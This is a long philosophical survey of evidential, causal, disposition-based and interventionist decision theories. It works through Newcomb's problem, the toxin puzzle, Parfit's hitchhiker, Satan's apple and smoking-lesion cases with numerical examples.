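In the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983), Jeffrey proposed, without relying on common causes, that an agent choose a *ratifiable* act, one that looks best to her when she supposes that she has finally decided on it. She still uses the evidential formula, but with the credences she expects to have once she has made up her mind. The test requires deciding and acting to be separate, since in Newcomb's problem she has to consider deciding to take one box and then taking both.

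Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate about final decisions but can't foresee a slip between the decision and the act. The values are then:

| Supposed decision | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box | 990,000 | 991,000 |
| Both boxes | 10,000 | 11,000 |

Taking both is better by 1,000 in each row, so it is the only ratifiable act. But if the predictor foresees slips with the same accuracy, somebody who decides on one box and then grabs both should expect to find box 2 empty. Each row then becomes 990,000 for taking one box and 11,000 for taking both, and taking one box is the only ratifiable act. Jeffrey's defense therefore works only if the decision provides nearly as much information as the act would. Jeffrey thought it did. He wrote that a prisoner who knows his own decision knows nearly as much about the other prisoner's choice as he will know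 after acting.

Some problems have no ratifiable act. In Death in Damascus, which Gibbard and Harper discussed, Death has an appointment with a traveler tomorrow and reliably predicts where she will be. In Khan's version, Tereza can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Survival is worth 10 and death 0, and fleeing subtracts 1 from either. Suppose Death is right 99% of the time. If she supposes that she has decided to stay, staying is worth 0.1 and fleeing 8.9. If she supposes that she has decided to flee, fleeing is worth −0.9 and staying 9.9. Neither act passes Jeffrey's test, though she must do one of them. Without the test, she should stay according to the evidential formula, because staying is worth 0.1 and fleeing −0.9. Such unstable choices are also a problem for causal decision theory.

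### What agents may not know about themselves

Lewis thought the tickle defense succeeded for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he wanted decision theory to advise partly rational people as well. Something besides beliefs and desires may influence their choices, or they may be unable to tell how strong their beliefs and desires are.

Even a small leak of this kind undoes the defense. Suppose that among smokers with the craving, 95% of carriers but only 75% of non-carriers continue, because the gene also works through a habit that nobody notices. For a smoker who knows that she has the craving, the probability of cancer is now 0.168 if she continues and 0.093 if she quits. The evidential formula again ranks quitting higher, by 2.8 units.

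Huttegger replies that every decision theory idealizes. A causal theorist must identify and weigh all the relevant causal relations before she can have credences in dependency hypotheses, and that may also be too hard for real people. He thinks we should compare the theories at their best to find out which is the better guide. That is reasonable, but the two theories don't work equally well under ignorance. The causal formula favors smoking in this example however little the smoker knows about herself, provided she knows that smoking doesn't cause cancer, whereas what the evidential formula favors depends on how much she knows about her own motivation.

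### Deliberation as a process

Neither Eells nor Jeffrey explained how an agent comes to know her final beliefs and desires. Skyrms modeled the process in 1982 and found that it can get stuck. His agent has a credence x that she will take both boxes. This credence rises when taking both has the higher evidential value and falls when taking one does. The gap between P(million given one box) and P(million given both boxes) shrinks to zero as x approaches 0 or 1, on the assumption that an agent who is almost sure what she will do already has nearly all the information her act could give her.

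Subtracting one value from the other gives

V(one box) − V(both boxes) = 1,000,000 × gap − 1,000

so taking one box has the higher value whenever the gap is above 0.001. For illustration, let the gap be 3.92x(1 − x), which is 0.98 when x is one half. An agent who starts there leans towards one box, so x falls and the gap shrinks with it. At about x = 0.00026, the two acts tie and she stops. If x fell any further, taking both would look better and push it back up. She ends up sure of taking both only if she starts with x above about 0.9997. Skyrms described the agent who gets stuck as almost sure about one box but "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". Since the acts tie, the evidential formula permits either, while causal decision theory forbids taking one box.

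Eells answered in 1984 with a model in which the agent also feels some urgency to decide and so avoids states of indecision. Huttegger objects that this urgency is not part of the agent's preferences, and that Eells was therefore proposing a new theory. Huttegger also doubts that urgency alone would push the agent towards taking both boxes rather than one.

In Huttegger's own model, x follows the same rule as before, but the two conditional probabilities also change during deliberation. They move towards each other whatever x is, and once they are equal they stay equal. Suppose they start at 0.99 and 0.01. At first x falls, because taking one box looks much better. When the gap between them drops below 0.001, x starts to rise and goes to 1. Skyrms's agent took a tie between the acts as a sign that she had nothing more to learn, but Huttegger's agent keeps deliberating because her act is still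 correlated with the contents of the box. If the two probabilities approach each other at the same speed, she finishes with credence 0.5 that the million is in the box. Other paths give other credences, but she ends up taking both boxes on all of them.

The model's result depends mainly on the assumption that deliberation gradually removes the correlation. The model does not derive this assumption from anything specific that the agent learns about herself. Huttegger points out that the correlation need not vanish for her to take both boxes, only become weak enough. With Newcomb's payoffs, however, the gap must be less than a tenth of a percentage point. If her self-examination stopped at a gap of one percentage point, taking one box would still have the higher expected value, by 9,000.

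Huttegger accepts that deliberation can stop short, for instance if the agent believes that the predictor knows more than she does about how she makes decisions. He says that an agent acts with *integrity* if her choice depends only on her credences, her utilities and a decision rule she endorses, and he claims agreement between the two theories only for agents who expect to act that way. This restores the defense for a well-defined group. But a being with an excellent record of predicting all sorts of people seems very likely to know things about them that they don't, so the agreement is least secure in the problem Nozick described.

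Khan applies the model to Death in Damascus and finds that it no longer gives a single answer. The two acts tie when P(Death in Aleppo given that Tereza stays) and P(Death in Aleppo given that she flees) add up to 0.9. If the two probabilities approach each other at the same speed, their sum stays constant, so Tereza ends up staying if the sum starts above 0.9 and fleeing if it starts below. If Death is 99% reliable, the sum starts at 1 and she stays. Some causal theorists would instead have her use a chance device that makes her flee with probability 0.474. To match that, Huttegger's process would have to follow a different path and reach the right point at exactly the right moment. Khan considers such an agreement forced.

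### Leaving things alone

The tickle defense depends on finding something for the agent to condition on, and Vassend describes everyday choices in which there may be no such thing. In one example, your computer usually works but sometimes freezes, you know nothing about repairs, and there is no shop nearby. You should leave the computer alone, because doing so won't change the probability that it works and tampering with it will lower that probability.

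An evidential theorist would naturally state these reasons by saying that P(works given left alone) equals P(works), and that P(works given tampering) is lower. But P(works) is an average of the two conditional probabilities, weighted by how likely you are to do each thing. Suppose the computer has malfunctioned about once every three weeks, so you give it a two-thirds chance of getting through the next week if you leave it alone. Tampering would reduce that chance to one third, and you are as likely to tamper as not. P(works) is then one half, and leaving the computer alone *raises* it to two thirds.

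Vassend concludes that an evidential theorist can't accept both reasons. The proof has a small gap, because both reasons hold if the probability of leaving the computer alone is 1, but this exception is of little help to someone who is still deciding.

Causal decision theory can accept both reasons because it distinguishes the undisturbed system from the system after an intervention. For example, a machine might have two parts, U and X, and work whenever their states match. U is equally likely to be in either of two states, and X copies it 90% of the time. Left alone, the machine works 90% of the time. Forcing X into one state cuts the causal link from U to X, so the machine works only half the time. The act and the result have no common cause here, so no tickle could make a difference.

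The evidential formula still recommends leaving the computer alone, by two thirds to one third, so the theories agree on the act but differ in their reasoning. Vassend thinks this matters because people often have no exact probabilities and have to rely on the two reasons directly. An evidential theorist could add the act to the causal graph and get the right conditional probabilities from that. Vassend replies that this means comparing the disturbed system with the undisturbed one, which is causal reasoning. If evidential theorists may take their probabilities from anywhere, they could also set P(cancer given smoking) equal to P(cancer given do(smoking)), which would make Eells's tickle defence unnecessary.

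Her better answer is that the computer's record comes from weeks when you left it alone, so the figure of two thirds already estimates P(works given left alone), and she doesn't need P(works). But the estimate is good only if this week is like the others. If you are leaving the computer alone because it has started making a strange noise, she has to condition on the noise, as the smoker did on her craving.

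## 1983–2010: choosing dispositions and plans instead of single acts

The evidential and causal formulas both score a single act at the moment of choice. From the 1980s on, several philosophers kept the ordinary notion of causation but applied it to something before the act, such as an intention, disposition or plan. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box happens too late to put the million in box 2, but an earlier disposition to take one box can do so, because the being detects the disposition and fills the box accordingly.

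### When the intention pays and the act doesn't

In 1983 the philosopher Gregory Kavka, who worked on nuclear deterrence, published the toxin puzzle. A billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. You needn't actually drink it, and you are free to change your mind after the money arrives. If the million is worth 100 to you and the illness costs you 10, the payoffs are:

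| | You intend to drink | You don't intend to drink |
|---|---|---|
| Drink | 90 | −10 |
| Don't drink | 100 | 0 |

The timeline has two branches:

- intention at midnight → payment in the morning
- intention at midnight → drinking in the afternoon → illness

Nothing you do in the afternoon affects the payment. You can check your bank balance by then, so even the evidential formula favors not drinking the toxin. Kavka argued that a rational person would foresee that she won't drink. Nobody can intend to do what she is sure she won't do, so she can't form the intention and gets nothing. Somebody who could intend to drink, and then did, would finish with 90.

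People still disagree about what to do in the toxin puzzle. In *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, Wapner (2024) built a mathematical model to find the optimal course of action, then rejected the model's solution as irrational. Wolfgang Spohn brought the puzzle into his causal argument for taking one box.

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, described a similar problem about a promise. Your car breaks down at midnight in a desert, and the only other driver around stops. You have no money with you, so you promise her a reward once she has driven you home. But you are a hopeless liar, and she can tell whether you will keep your word. Let the rescue be worth 100 and the reward cost you 10. The causal graph again has two branches:

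- your disposition → her judgment of you → the rescue
- your disposition → whether you pay

If you always do what is best for you at the time, you wouldn't pay once you got home, because paying can't cause a rescue that has already happened. The driver sees this and drives off, so you get 0, while someone who would pay gets 90. The driver doesn't have to be a very good judge for being disposed to pay to be better. If she is right with probability p, being disposed to pay is worth 90p and being disposed not to pay is worth 100(1 − p), so being disposed to pay is better when p is above 10/19, or about 0.53.

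Evidential decision theory doesn't help here either. When you decide whether to pay, you already know you are safe, so paying would give you no new evidence about the rescue.

### Gauthier's constrained maximizer

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier argued that paying is rational. He held that a disposition is rational if someone who has it can expect to do at least as well as she would with any other, and that an act expressing a rational disposition is itself rational, even if a different act would have been better for her at the time. Gauthier applied similar reasoning to the toxin. He argued that in the afternoon you should do whatever makes your life go best given the commitment you made at midnight, so you should drink.

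Gauthier was mainly interested in situations like the prisoner's dilemma. A *straightforward maximizer* always defects, whereas a *constrained maximizer* cooperates with people she takes to be constrained maximizers too. Gauthier assumed that people are translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions more accurately than by chance, but not perfectly.

Suppose that, with the earlier payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, constrained maximizers recognize each other 80% of the time and otherwise both defect, and that a straightforward maximizer fools a constrained one 10% of the time. If half the population is constrained, constrained maximizers average 1.35 and straightforward ones 1.10. If only one person in ten is constrained, the averages are 0.99 and 1.02. So even on Gauthier's view, being constrained is rational only if enough other people are constrained.

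In Newcomb's problem, his approach favors taking one box. People who are disposed before the prediction to take one box end up much richer on average than people disposed to take both. These averages match the evidential formula's scores, but in his approach they measure what the disposition *causes*. The two approaches give different recommendations in the smoking lesion problem. Changing somebody's disposition to smoke doesn't change her genes, so his approach favors the disposition to smoke, whereas the evidential formula favors quitting if she knows nothing about her craving.

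Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, restates Gauthier's idea in terms of plans: if following a plan that includes a later act maximizes expected utility at some time, you should do that act when the time comes. But the best plan changes from taking one box before the prediction is made to taking both afterward. The phrase "at some time" is therefore a problem, because Gauthier needs a reason to evaluate plans at the earlier time and his proposal doesn't supply one.

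### McClennen's resolute choice

Edward McClennen's answer, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), was to use the time at which the agent actually made up her mind. *Resolute choice* is carrying out a plan because it was the best plan when you adopted it, even where a fresh comparison would favor departing from it. It has two main rivals, and a small addition to Parfit's desert shows how they differ. Suppose that you could trek to a village before dark, which would be exhausting and is worth 50. If you wait for a car instead, it will be too late to walk. The driver who comes by is a perfect judge of what you will do at the end of the ride. The decision tree is:

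- Walk to the village: 50
- Wait for the driver
  - She sees that you won't pay and leaves you there: 0
  - She sees that you will pay and takes you home, where you pay: 90

| Type of chooser | How she decides | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Picks the plan that looks best now, without asking whether she will stick to it | Waits, meaning to pay; the driver sees that she would change her mind | 0 |
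| Sophisticated | Predicts her later choices and plans around them | Knows that she wouldn't pay, so she walks | 50 |
| Resolute | Picks the best plan and sticks to it | Waits, gets the ride and pays | 90 |

The sophisticated chooser predicts her later choices correctly, but she treats them as facts she has to live with. In a book he called "a brief for rationality as a positive capacity, not a liability", McClennen explained why he thought the standard theory went wrong here. It assumes that at each later point you should choose as though the problem began there, and an agent who drops this assumption can do better by the preferences she already has.

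In Newcomb's problem, a resolute chooser who knows about the prediction in advance resolves to take one box, and then does so. But in the usual version of the problem, you first hear about the prediction when you are already in front of the boxes. You then have no earlier resolution to carry out, so, as Greene points out, McClennen's theory recommends taking both boxes, just as causal decision theory does. The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou generalized the point in 2008, arguing that rules that require you to have actually committed yourself will sometimes lead to worse outcomes than rules based only on what you would have committed yourself to.

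### Rational irrationality

Parfit agreed that some dispositions benefit the people who have them, but denied that this makes it rational to act on them. In an example he took from the economist Thomas Schelling, a burglar threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man swallows a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug was rational, but what he does under its influence is still irrational. Parfit called this *rational irrationality*. A defender of causal decision theory can likewise say that in Newcomb's problem it would be rational to turn yourself into someone who takes one box, even though taking one box is irrational.

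Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, used threats to argue against Gauthier. In his example, you and I are alone on a desert island and cannot deceive each other. You become someone who always carries out threats, and you regularly threaten to set off a bomb in order to make me your slave. I can stay free only by becoming someone who ignores threats, so I do. It was in each person's interest to acquire their disposition. But if you threaten me anyway, and we both act on our dispositions, the bomb goes off. If rational dispositions make the acts that express them rational, as Gauthier claimed, then we both chose rationally in bringing about this disaster.

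Gauthier later narrowed his view, holding that it is rational to follow a plan only if you are then better off than you would have been had you never committed yourself to it. You should therefore pay the driver, because 90 is better than being left in the desert, and drink the toxin, because 90 is better than no money. You should not set off the bomb, because you would have been better off making no threat. In Newcomb's problem you should still take one box, because without the commitment you would expect to get only about $1,000. Greene notes that the revised view works for assurances but not for threats. If others can read you, they know that you won't carry out a threat that has failed, so the threat doesn't deter them.

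McClennen could answer that a resolute person, unlike a man on a drug, isn't compelled to do anything. McClennen describes her as "intentionally choosing to act on that resolve", and she can explain that she does so because people who reopen the question when they get home don't get the ride. This is a good answer to the charge that she has lost her reason, but it doesn't address Parfit's objection, which was about what she gains by paying *now*.

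Greene tries to close the gap by treating decision theory as an experimental science. An experimenter changes one thing, holds fixed whatever it doesn't affect, and measures the results. If she changes which act people perform, those who take both boxes get $1,000 more. If she changes which decision theory they have before the prediction, those whose theory recommends one box get the million. Greene thinks we should judge rationality by the second experiment, because if two people have the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck, it would be odd for the more rational one to do worse.

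Greene also rejects the old complaint that the predictor rewards irrationality, because the predictor rewards anyone it expects to take one box, whatever theory they hold. By contrast, if a demon killed people for accepting causal decision theory, their deaths wouldn't count against the theory, just as poisoning everyone who takes a flu medicine wouldn't show that the medicine doesn't work.

But Parfit could accept the results of both experiments. He denies that the rational act is the one recommended by the most successful theory, and no experiment tests that claim. The LessWrong post *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* makes the same objection to finding out which agents leave with the most money and then defining "reasonable" by what they do. Outside rewards for a disposition need not make the acts that follow from it more reasonable.

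### Fisher's critical point

In *Disposition-Based Decision Theory*, from around 2002, Justin Fisher tries to repair Gauthier's project. He compares dispositions from a *critical point*, the most recent time before the choice that would have been a natural opportunity for the normal shaping of dispositions. The agent asks which disposition would have had the best effects from then on, and performs the act that disposition calls for.

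In Newcomb's problem, Fisher puts the critical point before the visit to the predictor, so the theory recommends taking one box. This holds even if you never thought about such problems until you saw the boxes, because the critical point is a time when your dispositions could have formed differently, whether or not you resolved anything. That is an advantage over McClennen's theory for anyone who thinks a lack of warning shouldn't matter.

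Fisher thinks that intuitions about cases give no strong reason to prefer either his theory or causal decision theory. He argues instead that his theory better serves the purposes for which people actually use the notion of rationality. This is a different kind of answer to Parfit, since it makes the dispute partly about what the word "rational" is for. If people call choices irrational largely to encourage better habits, it makes sense to apply the word to habits first. But someone facing Newcomb's two boxes wants to know what to do, and she may not care much about the word's social purpose.

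Gary Drescher, a computer scientist, raised a more specific problem. Suppose the predictor took a complete snapshot of the universe before you were born and worked out your choice from that. Every natural opportunity to shape your dispositions comes after the prediction, so no disposition you might have acquired would have changed what is in box 2. Fisher's theory therefore recommends taking both boxes. Yet people who take one box still nearly always find the million, as in the original problem.

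A supporter of Fisher could move the critical point back to before your birth and count the tendencies of the physical system that eventually produced you as dispositions. This gets the million, but it is implausible to treat the beginning of the universe as an opportunity to shape your character. Greene prefers to accept the limitation. He says that if the prediction came before the agent existed, an experiment on its causes would test whatever generated the agent, not the agent's own rationality. This position is consistent but awkward for Greene, who began from the fact that one-boxers end up rich. One-boxers also end up rich in Drescher's case, and Greene now has to say that their success doesn't show that they chose well, which is what two-boxers say about Nozick's case.

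### Binding

Defenders of the standard theory could also say that the agents in these stories lacked a useful ability, *binding*, which means irrevocably committing yourself to a future course of action. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne made this argument in a 2004 paper, "Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding". One of their cases, Satan's Apple, involves no predictor.

Satan cuts an apple in half, cuts the remaining half in half, and so on forever. He offers Eve the first piece after one minute, the second 30 seconds later, the third 15 seconds after that, and so on, so he has offered her every piece by the end of the second minute. Each piece is worth its size to her (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on). But if she accepts infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from the Garden of Eden, an outcome worth −10 to her.

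Whatever Eve does about the other pieces, taking any one piece gains her a little and doesn't change whether she takes infinitely many. So she should take every piece, which leaves her with 1 − 10 = −9. Refusing them all would have left her with 0. If she could bind herself at the start, she could stop after 100 pieces and have nearly the whole apple. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne concluded that the ability to bind oneself is very useful, but that lacking it does not show a fault in Eve's reasoning or in decision theory.

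The corresponding advice in Newcomb's problem is to bind yourself to taking one box before the prediction, if you can. Schwarz calls this uncontroversial, and causal theorists can agree because the binding causes the million to be there. But he adds that binding turns your future self into an automaton that carries out a plan without deciding anything. The advice therefore doesn't show that someone still free to choose should take one box.

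The distinction is easy to miss. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz reports that many of his one-boxing students argued from the benefits of commitment rather than from the evidential formula. After some discussion, many of them agreed that their argument also supports taking one box when both boxes are transparent, although even the evidential formula favors taking both once you can see their contents.

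Christopher Meacham thinks that appealing to binding is a poor way to excuse the standard theory. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2009, in print 2010) first shows that this excuse would weaken causal decision theory's defense against "Why ain'cha rich?". Causal theorists often reply that evidential theorists sometimes end up poor too. The transparent boxes are one example, since a predictor who expects you to take both leaves one of them empty. Arntzenius gives another example, about baseball.

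The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before you place each bet, an infallible predictor tells you whether you will win it. Whatever she says, the evidential formula favors the Red Sox, because winning $2 is better than winning $1 and losing $1 is better than losing $2. So an evidential theorist always bets on the Red Sox and can expect to be down $7 after ten games. A causal theorist ignores the predictor, bets on the Yankees and can expect to be up $7.

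An evidential theorist who could bind herself in advance would avoid both losses. A causal theorist who could bind herself would still get only $1,000 in a Newcomb problem whose prediction was made before she was born. If a theory's failures don't count when binding would have prevented them, causal theorists have to excuse both of the evidential theorist's losses, but their own failure in this Newcomb problem still counts.

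Meacham also argues that it is a bad excuse to say that Eve would have been fine if she could have bound herself. Being able to bind herself would give her extra options, and so put her in a different decision problem. He agrees that a theory can't be at fault for a disaster that no theory could prevent without binding, but says that this disaster is not such a case, because his own rule prevents it.

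### Meacham's cohesive decision theory

His rule is to do now what you would have wanted to bind yourself to do. It doesn't require you to have made any resolution, and it takes no willpower or foresight. A *comprehensive strategy* assigns an act to every decision problem you could face, including every state of belief you could be in. *Cohesive decision theory* scores each strategy S by

CoEU(S) = sum over worlds w of C₀(w : S) · u(w)

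and recommends whatever act the best strategy assigns to your present situation. Here u is utility and C₀ is your *initial* credence, which could be the credence you started life with or the one you ought to have with no evidence at all. The colon is a placeholder. It can stand for conditioning on the strategy, which gives an evidential version, or for supposing the strategy causally.

Taking only the first n pieces is worth 1 − 1/2ⁿ to Eve, and taking them all is worth −9. No strategy is best, because taking one more piece improves on any finite number. Meacham therefore lets her settle for a strategy that is good enough, and she stays in Eden without binding herself.

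An obvious objection is that she should go by what she believes now, not by what she believed before she knew anything. Meacham answers that the strategy already uses her evidence, because it can assign different acts to different states of belief. Only the choice *between* strategies uses initial credences. (Updateless decision theory, which also dates from 2009, has a similar feature.)

On the evidential reading, cohesive decision theory recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, because people who follow that strategy nearly always get the million. It recommends the same when the boxes are transparent, so you would leave the $1,000 behind even though you can see the million. In the rare case where the predictor has made a mistake, you would take the empty box and get nothing. Meacham lists the transparent case among the counterintuitive consequences of his rule. According to Greene,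 Arntzenius calls people who take one box in that case "insane".

Greene prefers the causal reading, because on the evidential one the theory recommends not smoking in the smoking lesion problem. But on the causal reading, the advice in Newcomb's problem depends on your initial credence that you are living before the prediction, because a strategy can affect the prediction only if it hasn't been made yet. With a perfect predictor, the stakes are the same as for someone who wonders whether her choice causes the prediction, so you should take one box if that credence is above one in a thousand. Greene doubts that anyone can say what probability you should give to a date when you have no evidence about anything, and it would be strange if the right number of boxes depended on it.

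Meacham's rule also ignores the possibility that you won't follow the strategy. In his example, an alcoholic likes the atmosphere at her local bar but believes she will start drinking if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so cohesive decision theory recommends going. Ordinary evidential decision theory recommends staying home, which is surely better advice.

Schwarz describes a case in which someone who is certain to follow the best plan gets less money than they would have by acting without one. One door leads to a room with $7 in a transparent box. Another leads to a room with a black box and a white box, of which you may take one. A psychologist who is never wrong has worked out which of the two you *would* take and has put $10 in that one and nothing in the other. You have no idea which box you would take, so you think the money is equally likely to be in either. Going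 to the second room and taking the black box is therefore worth $5 on the causal way of scoring plans, and so is going there and taking the white box. The plan with the highest score is to take the $7. But if you walked into the second room and took whichever box you felt like taking, you would get $10.

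## 1994–2026: causal graphs and the choice as an intervention

Gauthier, McClennen and Meacham evaluated choices from some earlier standpoint. In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), the philosopher Clark Glymour and his student Christopher Meek focused on the moment of choice and asked what kind of event a choice is. They argued that much of the debate between causal and evidential decision theorists was misplaced. Both camps can use Jeffrey's formula, but they disagree about whether to condition on the act or on an intervention that brings the act about.

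The proposal relies on the *causal Markov condition*, a rule for inferring probabilities from a causal graph. Under this condition, once you know a variable's direct causes, the variable is uncorrelated with everything except its own effects. So if a graph includes all the relevant common causes, two variables can be correlated only if one causes the other, they have a common cause, or you have learned something about an effect they share.

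To represent an intervention, Meek and Glymour add a node that has an arrow into the act and no arrows into itself. The smoking lesion graph then has three arrows:

- gene → smoking
- gene → cancer
- intervention → smoking

The new node has three settings: make yourself smoke, make yourself quit, or leave your smoking to its usual causes. The gene and the intervention both affect smoking, but neither causes the other and they have no common cause, so they are uncorrelated. Intervening to smoke is therefore not evidence of the gene, although smoking is. In *Intervening is Conditioning*, Huber likewise holds that the probabilities after an intervention can count as conditional probabilities.

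### One graph, two answers

Jeffrey's smoking example, in which 30% of smokers carry the gene, gives both answers once his utilities are added. These are 100 for smoking without cancer, 95 for quitting without cancer, 1 for smoking with cancer, and 0 for quitting with cancer.

If you treat smoking as an observed event, you weight carriers by their 0.9 probability of smoking and non-carriers by their 0.5, which raises your credence in the gene. If you treat it as an intervention, you smoke whichever gene you have, so 1 replaces both 0.9 and 0.5, and your credence doesn't change. The utilities follow from the probabilities of cancer. Smoking as an observed event, for example, is worth 0.907 × 100 + 0.093 × 1, or about 90.8:

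| | Credence in the gene | Probability of cancer | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking, observed | 0.435 | 0.093 | 90.8 |
| Quitting, observed | 0.079 | 0.025 | 92.6 |
| Smoking, by intervention | 0.30 | 0.067 | 93.4 |
| Quitting, by intervention | 0.30 | 0.067 | 88.6 |

Treating the act as an intervention can also make it look more dangerous. Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, describes a case in which smoking does cause cancer, but a gene that makes people smoke also protects them from it, and the two effects cancel out. Suppose half the population has the gene, and that 80% of carriers but only 20% of non-carriers smoke. Carriers get cancer with probability 0.08 if they smoke and 0.02 if they don't; for non-carriers, the figures are 0.18 and 0.12. Cancer is then equally common among smokers and non-smokers, at 10%. Someone who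 doesn't know her genes and treats smoking as an observed event sees no danger in it. But an intervention to smoke gives her a 13% chance of cancer, compared with 7% for an intervention to abstain. Smoking because it looks harmless seems a worse mistake than quitting for no reason, because it raises her risk of cancer.

### Does choosing cut the arrows?

A researcher who chooses by lottery who will smoke knows that the gene didn't affect who was chosen. But a person who smokes because she wants to may want to because of the gene, so she needs some other justification for treating her choice as an intervention.

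Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who did much to develop causal graphs, appealed to common sense and held that agents should see themselves as intervening in every genuine decision. Stern disagrees, using the example of a Newcomb predictor who is right in every possible case, not just every case so far. If anything could set your choice independently of the state of mind she examined, your choice would differ from her prediction in some possible cases. There are no such cases, so you can't be intervening, even though you still have to decide which boxes to take.

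The predictor doesn't even have to be perfect. In the 2017 blog post *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*, Schwarz supposes that your disposition fully determines your choice, and that the predictor sometimes errs only because she misreads it. Nothing outside the graph influences the choice, so no intervention is possible. Schwarz answers the objection that you therefore have no real choice by pointing out that robots face decisions too, though hardly anyone thinks they have free will of that kind. An intervention also need not be something you do. For example, random electrical fluctuations in your muscles might sometimes make you reach for one box, and they would count as interventions in the technical sense because they are independent of your disposition.

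In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern replies on behalf of people who take both boxes. A choice is genuine only if it is causally independent of the other factors in the graph, and the norms of rationality apply only to genuine choices. Someone in Newcomb's problem should be confident that she isn't making a genuine choice, but she should decide as though she were. This gives the causal answer, but it has a serious drawback, because she has to ignore the situation she is almost certainly in and plan for one she considers very unlikely.

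If she gave both situations weight, even a small credence that she isn't intervening would overturn the causal answer. Suppose she has credence d that she isn't intervening, that the predictor is 99% accurate if she isn't, and that her act tells her nothing about whether she is. The million is then more probable by 0.98d if she takes one box than if she takes both. By Jeffrey's formula, taking one box is better when d is above 0.00102, or about one in 980. Stern (2019) notes in *Decision and Intervention* that Meek and Glymour don't say whether agents should regard themselves as intervening. He wants a theory that also advises people who are unsure, and with these payoffs almost everybody should be unsure enough for it to matter.

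### Probabilities for your own acts

Spohn found another reason to cut the arrows long before most philosophers used causal graphs. His 1976 principle is that a decision model must not contain probabilities for the acts the agent is choosing between. In *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, Spohn (1977) rejected Jeffrey's model because it assigns such probabilities.

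He argued that you don't need probabilities for your own actions to make a decision. To decide whether to smoke, you need to know how likely cancer is if you smoke and if you don't, and how much you would mind getting it, but not how likely you are to smoke. Bets can't reveal these probabilities either. Say you slightly prefer tea to coffee, and a friend offers to pay you $5 if you drink coffee, provided you pay her $100 if you drink tea. Normally, accepting a bet at those odds would show that you were more than 95% sure of winning. But you could accept this one even if you had been about to drink tea, because you can switch to coffee and collect the $5.

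The principle doesn't settle Newcomb's problem by itself. A model could leave out the probability that you take one box and still make the million 99% likely given that you do. Spohn also used the theory of causal graphs. If an arrow ran from the gene to smoking, the graph would need one probability of smoking for carriers and another for non-carriers. Combined with the probability of the gene, these would give an overall probability of smoking. So an act without a probability can't have causes in the agent's model, although it may have them in reality. An act without causes in the model can be evidence only about its effects, which is what causal decision theorists wanted.

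Isaac Levi held a related view, usually summarized as "deliberation crowds out prediction". Suppose you are certain that you will choose rationally, and you work out that taking both boxes is the only rational choice. You are then certain that you won't take only one box. Levi thought that something you are certain you won't do is no longer an option, so you have nothing left to deliberate about. On his view, anyone who is still deliberating therefore can't have predicted her choice.

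But people often predict their own choices. A man who has ordered the same lunch every day for a year can be 95% sure, while he reads the menu, that he will order it again, and he can still change his mind. Game theorists often assume that players know they are rational and can work out what they will do. The bet about tea shows that bets are a bad way to measure your credence in something you control, but you may still have that credence. Levi's argument is stronger, but it applies only to certainty, so it doesn't rule out being 95% sure of what you will choose.

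A weaker principle remains plausible, namely that being likely to do something is no reason to do it. Accepting this principle doesn't require deleting any arrows from the causal graph. A man choosing lunch from a menu can accept it and still think that his choice is evidence about his upbringing.

Stern suggests a compromise. A habitual smoker can reasonably consider the chance that she will smoke at the bar tonight *if she doesn't decide whether to*, but it may make no sense for her to consider the chance that she will smoke as a result of deliberating. The figures 0.9 and 0.5 in Jeffrey's example would then describe people who leave their smoking to habit. On this view, leaving it to habit is a third option besides smoking and quitting.

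### When you don't know the graph

In *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* (2016), Hitchcock extended Meek and Glymour's proposal to cases involving crystal balls and time travelers. He recommended drawing a causal graph for any decision problem to make explicit one's causal assumptions and the question one is asking. But he considered only agents who are certain of a single causal model.

Stern's *interventionist decision theory* drops that restriction. Its formula is Lewis's, with causal models in place of Lewis's dependency hypotheses:

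U(A) = sum over K of C(K) · V(do(A) and K)

Each K consists of a causal graph and a set of objective chances that fits it. Stern thinks such hypotheses are easier to use than Lewis's because they need to cover only the variables that matter to the decision and their common causes. They also let people reason directly from what causes what. Most people who think smoking is harmless in Fisher's example think so because smoking doesn't change their genes, without any theory of how to interpret "if I smoked".

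Suppose you know that cancer occurs in 9.3% of smokers and 2.5% of quitters, but nobody has tested for a gene. These figures fit Jeffrey's graph, and they also fit a graph with a single arrow, smoking → cancer. With the same utilities as before, the scores are:

| | A gene causes both | Smoking causes cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 93.4 | 90.8 |
| Quit | 88.6 | 92.6 |

If you think the two graphs are equally likely, smoking scores 92.1 and quitting 90.6. Quitting scores higher once your credence in the second graph is above about 0.72. The evidential formula gives smoking 90.8 and quitting 92.6 whichever graph is true, so a smoker who followed it and knew nothing else about herself would still quit if researchers discovered that cigarettes were harmless.

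Lewis weighted his hypotheses by unconditional credences, and Stern does too. Pearl instead used a single probability for each outcome given do(A), which can go wrong when you are unsure of the chances. Stern illustrates this with two weather forecasters. One gives an 80% chance of rain in New Orleans and an 80% chance of bad air in Shanghai. The other gives 40% for each. You know that one is right, but not which. If you see rain in New Orleans, you should trust the first forecaster more, so your credence in bad air in Shanghai rises from 0.6 to 0.67. The rain is evidence of bad air in Shanghai, even though the two events are causally unconnected and both forecasters consider them independent.

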